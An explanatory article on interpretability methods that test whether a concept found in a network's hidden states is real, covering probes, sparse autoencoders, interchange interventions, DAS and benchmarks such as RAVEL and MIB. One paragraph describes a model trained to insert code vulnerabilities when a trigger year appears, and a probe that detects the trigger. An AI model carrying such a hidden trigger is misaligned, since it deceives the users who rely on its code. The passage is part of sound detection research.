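# Testing whether a concept found in a neural network is real: swapping hidden states and studies with domain experts

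## What is claimed when a concept is called real

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the people who build a network choose how it learns but not what it learns. The result is a very large set of numbers without labels. Much interpretability research tries to supply the labels. A researcher finds a pattern in the numbers and says it stands for a country, a tissue type or a chess plan. Two kinds of test can check such a label. In one, the researcher swaps part of the network's internal state between two inputs and looks at whether the output changes as it should if the label is right. In the other, experts in the subject say whether they recognise the concept, or try to learn or use it.

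Suppose a language model completes "Toronto is in a country whose capital is" with "Ottawa". A researcher finds that the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, shift in one direction for Toronto, Calgary and Halifax but not for Lyon or Osaka, and reports that this direction encodes "Canada". This example is invented and simpler than real cases. The researcher's claim can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

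A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, every layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so the hidden state for "Toronto" accumulates information from layer to layer. One can treat a hidden state of, say, 4,000 numbers as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

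A concept is a property that researchers take a network to represent internally, such as "the city is in Canada". Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and people need not have a word for it. A concept vector is a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states that researchers take to stand for a concept. If $v$ stands for "Canada", the projection $v^\top h$ is a number that gives the strength of "Canada" in a hidden state $h$. Researchers look for directions because individual entries of $h$ often respond to several unrelated things. That directions are enough to represent concepts is a hypothesis, and in its strong form every hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. The survey finds support for a weaker form, in which some concepts work this way, and lists many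 counterexamples to the strong one. When one direction is not enough, researchers use a subspace, which is spanned by a small set of directions. "Which country" may well need a subspace, since it has nearly two hundred values.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. To build one for "Canada", a researcher would collect hidden states for a few thousand cities, label each city as Canadian or not, and fit the classifier's weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without such labels, that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. A researcher or another language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature and names it. The builders of a concept bottleneck model choose a list of named concepts before training. They train the network to predict those concepts first and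 then its answer from them, so in the example it would have to output "Canada" before it could output "Ottawa". Accuracy suffers when the list leaves out something the task needs. Newer variants let extra information through the bottleneck to recover accuracy, but some of what passes through then has no name.

These are the four claims that "the model encodes Canada here" can run together:

| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
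|---|---|---|
| The information is present | One can tell from the hidden state that Toronto is in Canada | A probe that works on cities outside its training set and beats a suitable control |
| The network uses it | The answer "Ottawa" depends on that information | An intervention: change the information and the answer changes |
| It is localised | This direction carries the country, and carries little else | Interventions here that change the country and leave unrelated facts alone, plus interventions elsewhere that leave the country alone |
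| It means what its label says | The direction stands for Canada, and not for "North America" or "cold place" | Inputs on which Canada and its usual companions come apart, and people who can judge the fit |

### Three levels of causal evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to interpretability. At the level of association, we observe whether A and B go together. At the level of intervention, we set A and see whether B changes. At the counterfactual level, we take a case that has already happened and ask whether B would have been different if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

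In the Toronto example, a probe that predicts "Canada" from the hidden state gives evidence at the level of association, which supports the claim that the country is decodable at that layer. In an interchange intervention, the researcher overwrites part of the hidden state with the values it has for Lyon. If the answer changes from "Ottawa" to "Paris" in many such runs, the researcher has evidence at the level of intervention that changing these values changes the answer under the conditions tested. The model might still be able to reach the answer without using these values, and the effect might not hold when the question is phrased differently.

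The counterfactual level is harder to define. It concerns a single run. If the model answered "Ottawa" for Toronto, would it have answered "Paris" had it placed the city in France? Pearl's method is to infer from the observed run everything that should stay fixed, change the one variable, and then compute the result. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary swaps perform only the second of these steps, and that most "counterfactual" claims in the field are interventional results described in stronger terms.

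The gap may be narrower for a neural network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write out a small network as a causal model in which a known function computes every variable from earlier ones, so nothing hidden remains to be inferred. Rerunning the Toronto prompt with altered numbers gives the counterfactual for those numbers, but not the counterfactual about the concept. "Had the model placed Toronto in France" doesn't specify any numbers, so somebody must first decide which numbers represent the country and which should stay the same, and the test was supposed to check that decision.

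### Why a probe shows only presence

A model that has memorised the pair Toronto–Ottawa can answer "Ottawa" without first identifying the country. It may still hold the information that Toronto is in Canada, left over from earlier processing or ready for some other task. A probe for "Canada" would then score very well, even though the model did not use that information to answer. Higher accuracy would not show that the model used it, because the probe does not examine the computation that produces the answer.

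Even showing that a concept is present takes some care. The probe may pick up a correlate of the concept, such as a style of place name. A flexible probe may also fit patterns that have little to do with what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019, which is to train the same kind of probe on the same inputs with random labels. Barez and colleagues define the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. If a probe reaches 95% on "Canada" and 90% on random labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the network represents Canada.

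To get from presence to use, someone has to intervene. One way is to delete what the probe found. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces the hidden state $h$ by

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which removes the component along $w$ and keeps the rest, and then measures how much worse the network does. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. Their result, as Joshi and colleagues report it, is that the accuracy of a probe does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. The deletion has its own weak spots. If performance holds up, the network may keep a second copy of the information somewhere else. If performance collapses, the deletion may have damaged neighbouring concepts.

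Sometimes it is enough to show that a concept is present in a model's hidden states. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the direction given by the difference between average hidden states on simple contrasting prompts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The detector distinguished triggered cases from the others with an area under the ROC curve above 99%, where guessing gives 50%. Such a detector can be useful without any account of how the model produces the vulnerable code, as long as no one claims that the direction is the mechanism.

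Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of claim the wording implied with the level the method could support. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording stronger than the evidence, or 47% in a more lenient recount. These figures are rough because language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately. They also depend on counting "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual language, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". The count therefore measures how easily readers could infer too much from the wording, rather than how many findings are wrong.

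### Where the concept is, and what it means

A concept can matter to the network without being in any one place, so localisation needs separate evidence. Barez and colleagues offer three measures for a candidate part of the network. Necessity is the share of the network's score on a task that is lost when the researcher replaces that part's values with neutral ones. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher instead replaces the values everywhere else. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours.

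A specificity score depends on which controls the researcher chooses. If the researcher changes Toronto's country to France, the model's answer about the currency should change too, because the currency follows from the country, but its answer about the number of letters in "Toronto" should not. A low score can therefore mean either that the direction mixes several concepts or that the researcher chose controls that depend on the country. A high score does not show that the direction is the only structure carrying the concept. The survey makes this point about refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request. Researchers have found a direction that increases or decreases refusal, but other structures in the same model may also carry it.

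A direction can pass on all three measures and still have the wrong label. If every non-Canadian city in the data is in Europe or Asia, "Canada" and "North America" fit the direction equally well, and the experiment can't distinguish them without a North American city outside Canada, such as Chicago. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label applies to a feature relative to the contrast set used to test it. Their example is a feature for honesty that could equally be one for formality, if the honest texts in the data are also the formal ones.

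SAE features are exposed to this problem from the start, because nothing in their training refers to meaning. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \psi(\phi(h)) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \phi(h) \rVert_1,$$

where $\phi$ turns the hidden state into features, $\psi$ turns the features back into a hidden state, and the second term penalises having many features active at once. On the first term alone, one could remix the features in any invertible way, undo the remix in $\psi$, and get exactly the same score. The penalty narrows the choice but does not guarantee a single solution, so a feature that blends Canada with ice hockey can be as good by this measure as one that keeps them apart. A written description that correctly predicts when the feature is active is still evidence at the level of association.

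Philosophers asked a version of this question earlier. Geiger and colleagues take up the view that an internal state gets its content from its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, the "Canada" direction would deserve its name if mentions of Calgary and the Mounties strengthen it, and if strengthening it leads to Ottawa, Canadian currency and whatever else follows from being in Canada. The result depends heavily on how freely a researcher may translate hidden states into concepts. Lax rules allow too many claims about what a system represents, and a sufficiently flexible translation can find a neat causal account even in a network with random weights.

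### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the network's actual computation, and plausible if it seems reasonable to people. Barez and colleagues credit the contrast to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). A feature that is active on maple leaves, Toronto and hockey scores makes a plausible "Canada" feature, but if the network answers the capital question from a memorised list, explaining that answer by the feature is unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a network identified the country from an odd mixture of spelling patterns and neighbouring words, a correct description of this would seem unreasonable to people.

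Swapping hidden states tests faithfulness, because the evidence comes from the network's own output. Asking people mainly tests plausibility. A pathologist may recognise a tissue type in the images that activate a feature, but she has no special knowledge of the network. Her agreement is therefore good evidence that the label suits those images, but weak evidence that the network relies on what she sees in them. According to the survey, the field gives more attention to whether explanations are understandable than to whether they are faithful, and so rewards persuasive ones.

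### The missing ground truth

Claims that a concept is real would be easier to test with ground truth, an independent record of which concepts a network has and where they are. Nobody has such a record for a network that has learned from data. The missing information depends on where the researcher starts.

Researchers know what "Canada" means, but not which numbers inside the model encode the country, or whether any do. They can look up which cities are Canadian, so they can predict what the model should answer after the country is changed. Swapping tests suit this situation well because they need a predicted output to compare with the actual one.

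When an SAE or another search discovers a concept, researchers start with its exact direction and have to work out what it stands for. Often a familiar word will do. Sometimes no word exists, and a researcher who insists on one may force a human category onto something that only partly matches it. In that case there is also no reference source from which to predict the output, which is one reason why researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero tried to teach them to grandmasters.

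Because there are no true labels, Joshi and colleagues propose asking which distinctions the available tests can reveal, instead of whether a method has recovered the true concepts. They compare this to testing two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which seem identical when looked at, weighed or picked up, but which a magnet can tell apart. Any verdict on the "Canada" direction is therefore relative to the cities, questions and interventions tried so far, and the next set of inputs may split what had looked like one concept into two.

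## Swapping hidden states between two inputs

To test by swapping whether a model represents the country, a researcher first needs a hypothesis about the steps between input and output. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model completes "Toronto is in a country whose capital is" by getting the country from the city and then the capital from the country. One can write this as a small program with one intermediate variable, the country. An interchange intervention compares the model with that program:

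1. Run the model on the base input, here the Toronto prompt. The answer is "Ottawa".
2. Run it on the source input, the same prompt with Lyon in place of Toronto, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
3. Work out what the program predicts. With Toronto as its input but the country set to the value it has for Lyon, the program outputs "Paris".
4. Run the model on the base input again, overwrite the chosen part of the hidden state with the value recorded from the source, and let the remaining layers compute from there.
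5. Compare the model's new answer with the prediction.

In this example the prediction is the same as the source's own answer, so a swap that copied everything about Lyon would also pass. A test is harder to pass when the prediction differs from both original answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes an addition task in which the carried 1 is a possible intermediate variable. The ones digits carry in 12 + 9 but not in 13 + 25. If part of the hidden state holds the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 21 to 11. Neither sum equals 11, and few other hypotheses would predict that answer.

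The main advantage of swapping is that the replacement values come from a real run of the model. Other interventions, which add noise or set part of the network to a constant, may give that part values it never normally takes. A swap may still create a combination that no natural input would produce, such as one part's values from the Lyon input with the rest from the Toronto input.

One swap proves little, so researchers run many and report the share that come out as predicted. For $N$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$, the interchange intervention accuracy is

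$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{model}_{\text{swap}}(b_i, s_i) = \text{program}_{\text{swap}}(b_i, s_i)\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, point out that a high IIA supports the hypothesis on the pairs tested, but does not by itself establish that the network implements the program exactly.

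The average also depends on which pairs it includes. If the base is Toronto and the source is Calgary, the program predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing counts as a success. For a yes-or-no variable whose two values are equally common, the program predicts no change for half of random pairs. An IIA of 50% could then come from a part of the hidden state that has no influence on the answer, so the pairs for which the program predicts a change should be scored separately.

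### Swapping along a direction

The hypothesis says which variable to change but not which numbers to overwrite. Overwriting the whole hidden state would move the country along with everything else that distinguishes Lyon from Toronto. To move only part of it, the researcher picks $k$ directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1, and writes them as the rows of a matrix $Q$. The swap is then

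$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{source}}.$$

The matrix $Q^\top Q$ keeps the component of a hidden state that lies in the chosen subspace, and $I - Q^\top Q$ keeps the rest. The new state therefore has the source's values inside the subspace and the base's values outside it.

Take a hidden state of only two numbers and a single direction $q = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the base be $(3, 1)$ and the source $(0, 4)$. The reading of the base along $q$ is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$, and that of the source is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. To raise the base's reading from 2.6 to 3.2, one adds 0.6 times $q$:

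$$h_{\text{new}} = (3, 1) + 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, 1.48).$$

The direction at right angles to $q$ is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The reading along it is $-2.4 + 0.6 = -1.8$ for the base and $-2.688 + 0.888 = -1.8$ for the swapped state. The swap changed both of the original numbers, but the only reading it changed is the one along $q$.

Suppose we instead swap a single neuron, meaning one entry of the hidden state. Copying the first number from the source gives $(0, 1)$, which has a component of 0.8 along $q$ and 0.6 at right angles to it. Neither component matches that of the base or the source. If the network stores the country along $q$ and something else at right angles to it, this swap corrupts both.

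*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network in which this leads to the wrong conclusion. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden numbers are roughly $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. It gives the correct output for all four possible inputs.

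Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ the second. With base $(0, 1)$ and source $(1, 1)$, setting the first input's variable to its source value should produce "true". Copying $h_1$ from the source gives a sum of $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which is too low, so the network still outputs "false". A researcher who tested only individual neurons would conclude that the network does not keep the two inputs apart. But the hidden state's component along $(0.94, 0.34)$ equals $x_1$. Swapping along that direction gives $(0.60, 1.28)$, whose sum of 1.88 is enough for "true", so the hypothesis failed only because of the choice of coordinates.

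### Learning the subspace

In a network with thousands of hidden numbers nobody can find such a direction by inspection. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues proposed in the same paper, learns it from examples. The researcher fixes a layer, a token and a number of directions $k$, and prepares pairs of inputs, each labelled with the output $y$ that the program predicts after the swap. DAS then adjusts $Q$ by gradient descent to minimise

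$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(y_{b,s} \mid b,\ h \leftarrow (I - Q^\top Q)h_b + Q^\top Q h_s\big),$$

which makes the predicted answer as probable as possible after the swap. The network's own weights stay frozen, and the rows of $Q$ stay at right angles to each other throughout. The final score comes from pairs that DAS did not train on.

Unlike a probe, DAS searches for a direction whose replacement makes the model answer as if the country were different, so it can avoid selecting a copy of the country information that is readable but doesn't affect the answer. But because DAS searches for swaps that succeed, it may also find some that succeed for the wrong reason.

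Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two tasks. In one, a network receives four items $w, x, y, z$ and must output "true" if the pairs $(w, x)$ and $(y, z)$ are both equal or both unequal, and "false" otherwise. The hypothesised program first computes whether $w = x$ and whether $y = z$, then compares the two results. DAS found subspaces for both intermediate results with an IIA of 100%.

The other task used a pretrained language model that Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. The hypothesised variable was whether the first sentence's word entails the second's, as "dog" entails "mammal". IIA was again 100%, but further analysis showed that the subspace split into a part for each word. It held the identities of "dog" and "mammal", and swapping it transferred the relation only because it transferred both words.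 The subspaces in the matching task could not be split in this way. Since IIA was 100% in both tasks, only the further analysis revealed that "entailment" was the wrong label for what this model's subspace held.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

If a concept is localised, a swap can change it without disturbing unrelated attributes. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in 2024, scores separately whether a swap changes the target attribute and whether it leaves other attributes alone. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The base prompt asks about one attribute of an entity, such as the field that Albert Einstein studied, and the source prompt mentions another entity of the same type, such as Marie Curie. The answer should change from physics to chemistry if the researcher swaps the part of the hidden state claimed to encode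 field of study, but remain physics if the swapped part is claimed to encode year of birth.

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as intended, and the Iso score (for isolation) is the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. The Disentangle score is their average. A method that replaces the model's entire representation of Einstein would ideally score 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso, while one that replaces nothing would score 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso. Neither method separates attributes, but both average 50%, so only a Disentangle score above 50% is evidence that a method has separated one attribute from another.

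RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs, and uses DAS as a baseline. With ordinary DAS, the researcher chooses the token, often the last one in the entity's name, but that choice does not work for every entity. HyperDAS adds a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" as input and selects both the tokens and the subspace. In one case it selected "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", and replaced the values in its country subspace with those from "Paris" in the sentence "I love Paris". The model then completed "Vienna is in" with "France". Sun and colleagues report that HyperDAS achieved the best RAVEL result up to that time on Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and that results improved further when they trained a separate HyperDAS for each type of entity.

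Sun and colleagues used a subspace of 128 dimensions out of 4,096. This is only about 3% of the hidden state, but far more than the single direction that the phrase "the country direction" suggests. The second network also introduces a new risk. If it has access to which attribute the base prompt asks about, it could learn to intervene only when that is the targeted attribute, and score well on Iso without separating the attributes. They discuss this kind of false positive and chose the design and training partly to limit it.

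### A common benchmark

MIB (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares methods on the same tasks and pairs of inputs. In one of its two tracks, which concerns concepts, a method must propose a place in the network and a way of dividing the hidden state there into features. The benchmark then checks whether swapping the chosen features has the effect that the hypothesised program predicts. Mueller and colleagues included two tasks that are often used in the field, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits and completing sentences with the right name. They also included two tasks that few or no earlier studies had examined this way, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and school science questions.

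A swap test makes sense only if the model can do the task. Of the four language models in the benchmark, GPT-2 Small picks the right name in 92% of sentences but gets 6% of the colour questions and none of the additions right. A failed swap on addition in this model would therefore not show anything about how networks represent a carry. Llama-3.1 8B scores 69% on the names, 92% on the colour questions and 95% on addition.

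The source inputs also determine which hypotheses a test can tell apart. In the multiple-choice tasks, some sources label their options with different symbols. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the answer is D, while the source has options W to Z and the answer is X, the second option. The model should now output B if the swapped part holds the answer's position, and X if it holds the answer's letter. If both questions had options A to D, the two hypotheses would predict the same output. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairing of bases and sources for everyone, because changing the sources changes the task.

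DAS did best on this track, while SAE features were no better than individual neurons. This is evidence against the idea that SAE features match the variables in these programs. But the comparison favours DAS, because DAS learns from labelled swaps of the kind that the benchmark scores and SAEs do not. The ranking is more useful for choosing a method for a concept that already has a name and a program than for judging how well SAEs find concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

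Learning the subspace may not account for all of DAS's success. Chang and colleagues built a method that learns no rotation. For each candidate place in the network, they record how a swap there changes the output over many pairs, then match these records to the changes expected for each variable in the program. On MIB's multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, swaps along principal components (the directions in which hidden states vary most) came within 3.5 percentage points of full DAS. When they used the matching only to choose where to run DAS, accuracy stayed close to that of the full search at about a twentieth of the running time. On this task, then, much of DAS's accuracy comes from finding the right place, and fairly ordinary directions account for most of the rest.

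### Swapping countries in a vision-language model

All the methods so far use swaps to fit or select the part that is swapped. Another approach is to choose the directions without swaps and then use swaps to test them. Huang and Wang (2026) do this in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, with models that take both images and text. In their main experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B is given an image of a national flag and asked to name either the country or its capital. They then try to replace the model's internal representation of Canada with that of Australia while the Canadian flag stays in the input.

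Their directions each correspond to a word in the model's vocabulary. They estimate a matrix $J$ that describes how a small change in the hidden state at a given layer affects the final hidden state, averaged over many inputs. The model computes its next word from this final hidden state. If $u_w$ is the list of output weights for the word $w$, then $J^\top u_w$ is the direction in which a small step raises the score of $w$ fastest. "Canada" and "Australia" each have such a direction.

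The simpler of the two main interventions is the pairwise lens-coordinate swap, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 for language models. It expresses the hidden state in terms of the "Canada" and "Australia" directions, exchanges the two coordinates and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the coordinates are 5 for Canada and 1 for Australia, they become 1 and 5. This is not strictly an interchange intervention, because both numbers come from the same run, on the Canadian flag.

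Subspace replacement does use a second input. Huang and Wang run the model on the Australian flag with the same question, then apply the swap formula given earlier to a subspace spanned by several word directions for each country. For the broader sets, they choose words greedily by how well their directions together reconstruct the difference between the hidden state for one country and the average for others. The set for Canada includes "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple".

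The pairwise swap changed the answer to "which country" to "Australia", but the answer about the capital remained "Ottawa". Subspace replacement with a greedy set of up to 25 words per country changed both answers, to "Australia" and "Canberra". Across all the flags, subspace replacement redirected nearly every answer about the country with any of the word sets. The choice of words mattered much more for capitals. Greedy sets of five words redirected nearly every answer, while sets of about eight alternative forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half. So a direction that controls the word "Canada" in the output may contain little of what the model uses to compute other things from Canada, such as its capital.

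Huang and Wang excluded the words for the capitals when they selected directions for this test, which removes the most obvious way the larger sets could write the new capital directly into the hidden state. Other ways may remain, because word directions overlap and they edited every layer of the language part, including late layers where the Australian run may already contain "Canberra". When they edited only three, five or nine neighbouring layers, the wider windows kept a clear advantage on capitals even late in the network. The swapped part therefore covers few directions but many layers.

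The country swap had mixed results on other questions. When Ireland was replaced with Tunisia, the capital changed from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and the currency from "EUR" to "TND", but the internet domain and telephone code did not change to Tunisia's. On questions that required a further step, the swap sometimes removed the old answer without producing the new one. For example, when Denmark was replaced with Jamaica and the model was asked for the code of an airport serving the capital, its answer changed from "CPH" (Copenhagen) to "SIN" instead of "KIN" (Kingston).

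The answers to these questions all follow from the country, so they measure how much the swap changes but not what it leaves unchanged. In RAVEL's terms, there is a Cause score but no Iso score. In Huang and Wang's own control, replacing the entire hidden state at every layer gave the desired answer every time on every task, so getting the desired answers does not show that a swap is localised.

Their other test examines localisation more directly. They ran the model on each flag and on a plain grey image, with the same question about the capital. To test sufficiency, they copied the country part of the hidden state from the flag run into the grey run and checked whether the right answer appeared. To test necessity, they copied the grey run's country part into the flag run and checked whether the right answer disappeared. With greedy sets of up to 35 words, the country part restored about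 85% of the answers, but it was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases. The model could usually name the capital even without the country part, so other parts of the hidden state must support the same answer. Across nine models from three families, necessity fell as the models grew larger.

The effect of a swap also depends on where in the prompt it is made. Huang and Wang cite a 2026 experiment by Zahedi and colleagues that used text questions, such as asking for the capital of the state or country that a given city is in. The state or country could be read from the hidden states both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often.

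### Moving a word's states between two models

An interchange intervention normally uses one network and two inputs. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) instead used one input and two versions of a network to locate the effect of some extra training. Their network, Show-o2, answers questions and generates images. They can insert a word's hidden state into a request for a picture, and the picture gives some idea of what that state contains.

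Braun and colleagues used training stories in which something either happens to an object or doesn't. In one pair, a slice of white bread either goes into the toaster for three minutes or stays in its bag, and the question is whether the slice is now white or brown. They trained small additions to the network's weights until the hidden state of the word for the object produced a picture of the right outcome. The network's answers also improved, although the researchers never trained them directly.

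For the swap they used 56 stories. They gave the same story and question to the trained and the untrained network, and at every layer replaced the untrained network's hidden state for the subject word with the trained one. The untrained network computed everything else. Without the swap it answered 41 of the 56 correctly. They repeated the experiment with networks from three training runs:

| Training run | Correct after the swap | Correct in the trained network | Average margin after the swap | Average margin in the trained network | Share of the margin gain carried |
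|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 47 | 1.38 | 1.97 | 38% |
| Second | 47 | 46 | 1.43 | 2.07 | 39% |
| Third | 49 | 51 | 1.53 | 3.50 | 21% |

The margin is the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers, averaged over both orders in which the question can list them. It was 1.02 in the untrained network. The last column is the gain from the swap divided by the gain from training. For the first run, this is $(1.38 - 1.02)/(1.97 - 1.02)$, or 38%.

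The swapped network gives about as many correct answers as the trained ones, so by that measure the subject word seems to carry nearly the whole effect. The margins suggest a much weaker effect. An answer changes as soon as the margin crosses zero, so a small change is enough to correct the answer for stories that the untrained network got only slightly wrong. Between 61% and 79% of the average gain did not transfer with the subject word, so the effect is only partly localised. The part that did not transfer probably depends on how the trained network processes the rest of the text. IIA has the same limitation, because it also counts answers without measuring how close each one was.

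Two controls support the part of the effect that did transfer. Replacing a hidden state with itself reproduced every margin exactly, so the procedure itself adds no change. Replacing only the state that enters the last layer left the average margin within 0.01 of its original value, so the information has to reach the rest of the network in earlier layers. But the swap moved the word's entire hidden state, and Braun and colleagues note that it does not isolate the information shown in the pictures. A picture of brown toast and a corrected answer could come from different parts of the same hidden state.

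## Swapping hidden states when the inputs change

DAS learns a subspace from pairs of inputs, and researchers usually score it on more pairs of the same kind. If every prompt has the form "Toronto is in a country whose capital is", the subspace may fit something peculiar to that wording. Researchers can check for this by testing the subspace under a distribution shift, where the test inputs differ in kind from those used to find it. The new prompts could contain typing errors, be in another language or phrase the question differently. These changes don't affect which country Toronto is in, so if the model gets the capital from the country, the same subspace should still carry the country.

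This kind of test rules out most wrong hypotheses. On a fixed set of prompts, many features of the hidden state correlate with the right answer, so a researcher who looks only at those prompts can't tell which features the model relies on. When the wording changes, a feature the model doesn't rely on may no longer correlate with the right answer.

A failed swap is hard to interpret on shifted inputs because the model itself often does worse on them. The researcher may have mislabelled the subspace, or the model may no longer compute the variable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) make use of the second possibility in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. If the model gets its right answers by computing a certain variable, then checking whether it has computed that variable should help predict which of its answers on shifted inputs are right.

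### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues ran their shift experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of five tasks, they used DAS on familiar inputs to find the subspace for the intermediate variable in a program proposed by earlier studies. They then changed each task's inputs in two ways, both of which lowered the model's accuracy without changing the correct procedure.

| Task | Variable in the program | First shift | Second shift |
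|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Whether it is the first or the second name | Names in Chinese (98% → 83%) | Rephrased prompt (98% → 71%) |
| Decide whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | Another currency symbol (96% → 91%) | Typing errors (96% → 80%) |
| Name the country of a city | The country | Prompt template in Japanese (90% → 86%) | Different worked examples (90% → 78%) |
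| Answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | The position of the chosen option | Options labelled with words (65% → 60%) | A distracting extra option (65% → 55%) |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97% → 96%) | Rephrased prompt (97% → 92%) |

In the last task, the instructions tell the model to act as if it had never heard of the Harry Potter books, and the user then asks which book a passage comes from. An answer counts as correct if it doesn't reveal the book. The distracting option in the multiple-choice task reads "The correct answer is A", and Huang and colleagues removed the questions whose correct answer was A.

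A small change to the input can change a model's answer. Huang and colleagues' conference poster shows an abstract algebra question whose answer is 4. When the options were labelled A to D, the model correctly chose B (4). When they were labelled Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, it chose Delta (6), although the mathematics and the order of the options were the same.

### Counterfactual simulation

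Their main method, counterfactual simulation, is an interchange intervention with a shifted input as the source and a familiar one as the base. The first task is a version of indirect object identification, in which a sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names. Suppose the shifted sentence says that Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the office, and that Li Bai decided to give a cup to someone. The model answers "Du Fu", the second name. The question is whether it reached that answer by working out the position "second".

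To check, the researcher takes the value of the position subspace from the run on the Chinese sentence and inserts it into a run on a familiar English sentence that the model gets right. In the English sentence, Mary and John were working at the station, and John decided to give a book to someone. The model normally answers "Mary", the first name. If the inserted value stands for "second", the answer should change to "John". This change would be hard to explain unless the subspace carried the position, because "John" is the wrong answer for the English sentence and neither name occurs in the Chinese one.

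Huang and colleagues repeat this with $k$ familiar inputs $b_1, \dots, b_k$ and score the shifted input $x$ by the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{model}\big(b_i,\ h \leftarrow (I - Q^\top Q)h_{b_i} + Q^\top Q h_x\big) = y_i\,\big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer that the program gives for $b_i$ when its variable has the value from $x$. The directions in $Q$ come from familiar inputs and stay fixed. The part of the hidden state outside the subspace, which Huang and colleagues call the background, comes from a different familiar input each time. In their notation the average estimates

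$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big],$$

the probability of the answer $Y$ given the variable $V$, averaged over backgrounds $B$. A high score means that the variable leads to the predicted answer whatever else is in the hidden state, and the method takes this as a sign that the model's answer to the shifted input is right.

Computing $y_i$ requires deciding which position the shifted sentence should have passed on. Huang and colleagues allow inferring this position from either the model's answer or the sentence itself. Inferring it from the answer makes the score measure whether the answer and the internal value agree, so it would miss a case in which the model computes the wrong position and answers accordingly. Inferring it from the sentence would catch that case, but anyone who can do so already knows the right answer and doesn't need to predict whether the model found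 it.

Comparing answers also requires a rule for interpreting them. When no such rule is available, Huang and colleagues use the probability that the model gives to the first few words of the predicted output. This works less well when the model can answer in free text. On the price task with another currency symbol, the method scored 0.856 using a rule and 0.624 using word probabilities, while guessing would score 0.5.

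### Predicting right and wrong answers

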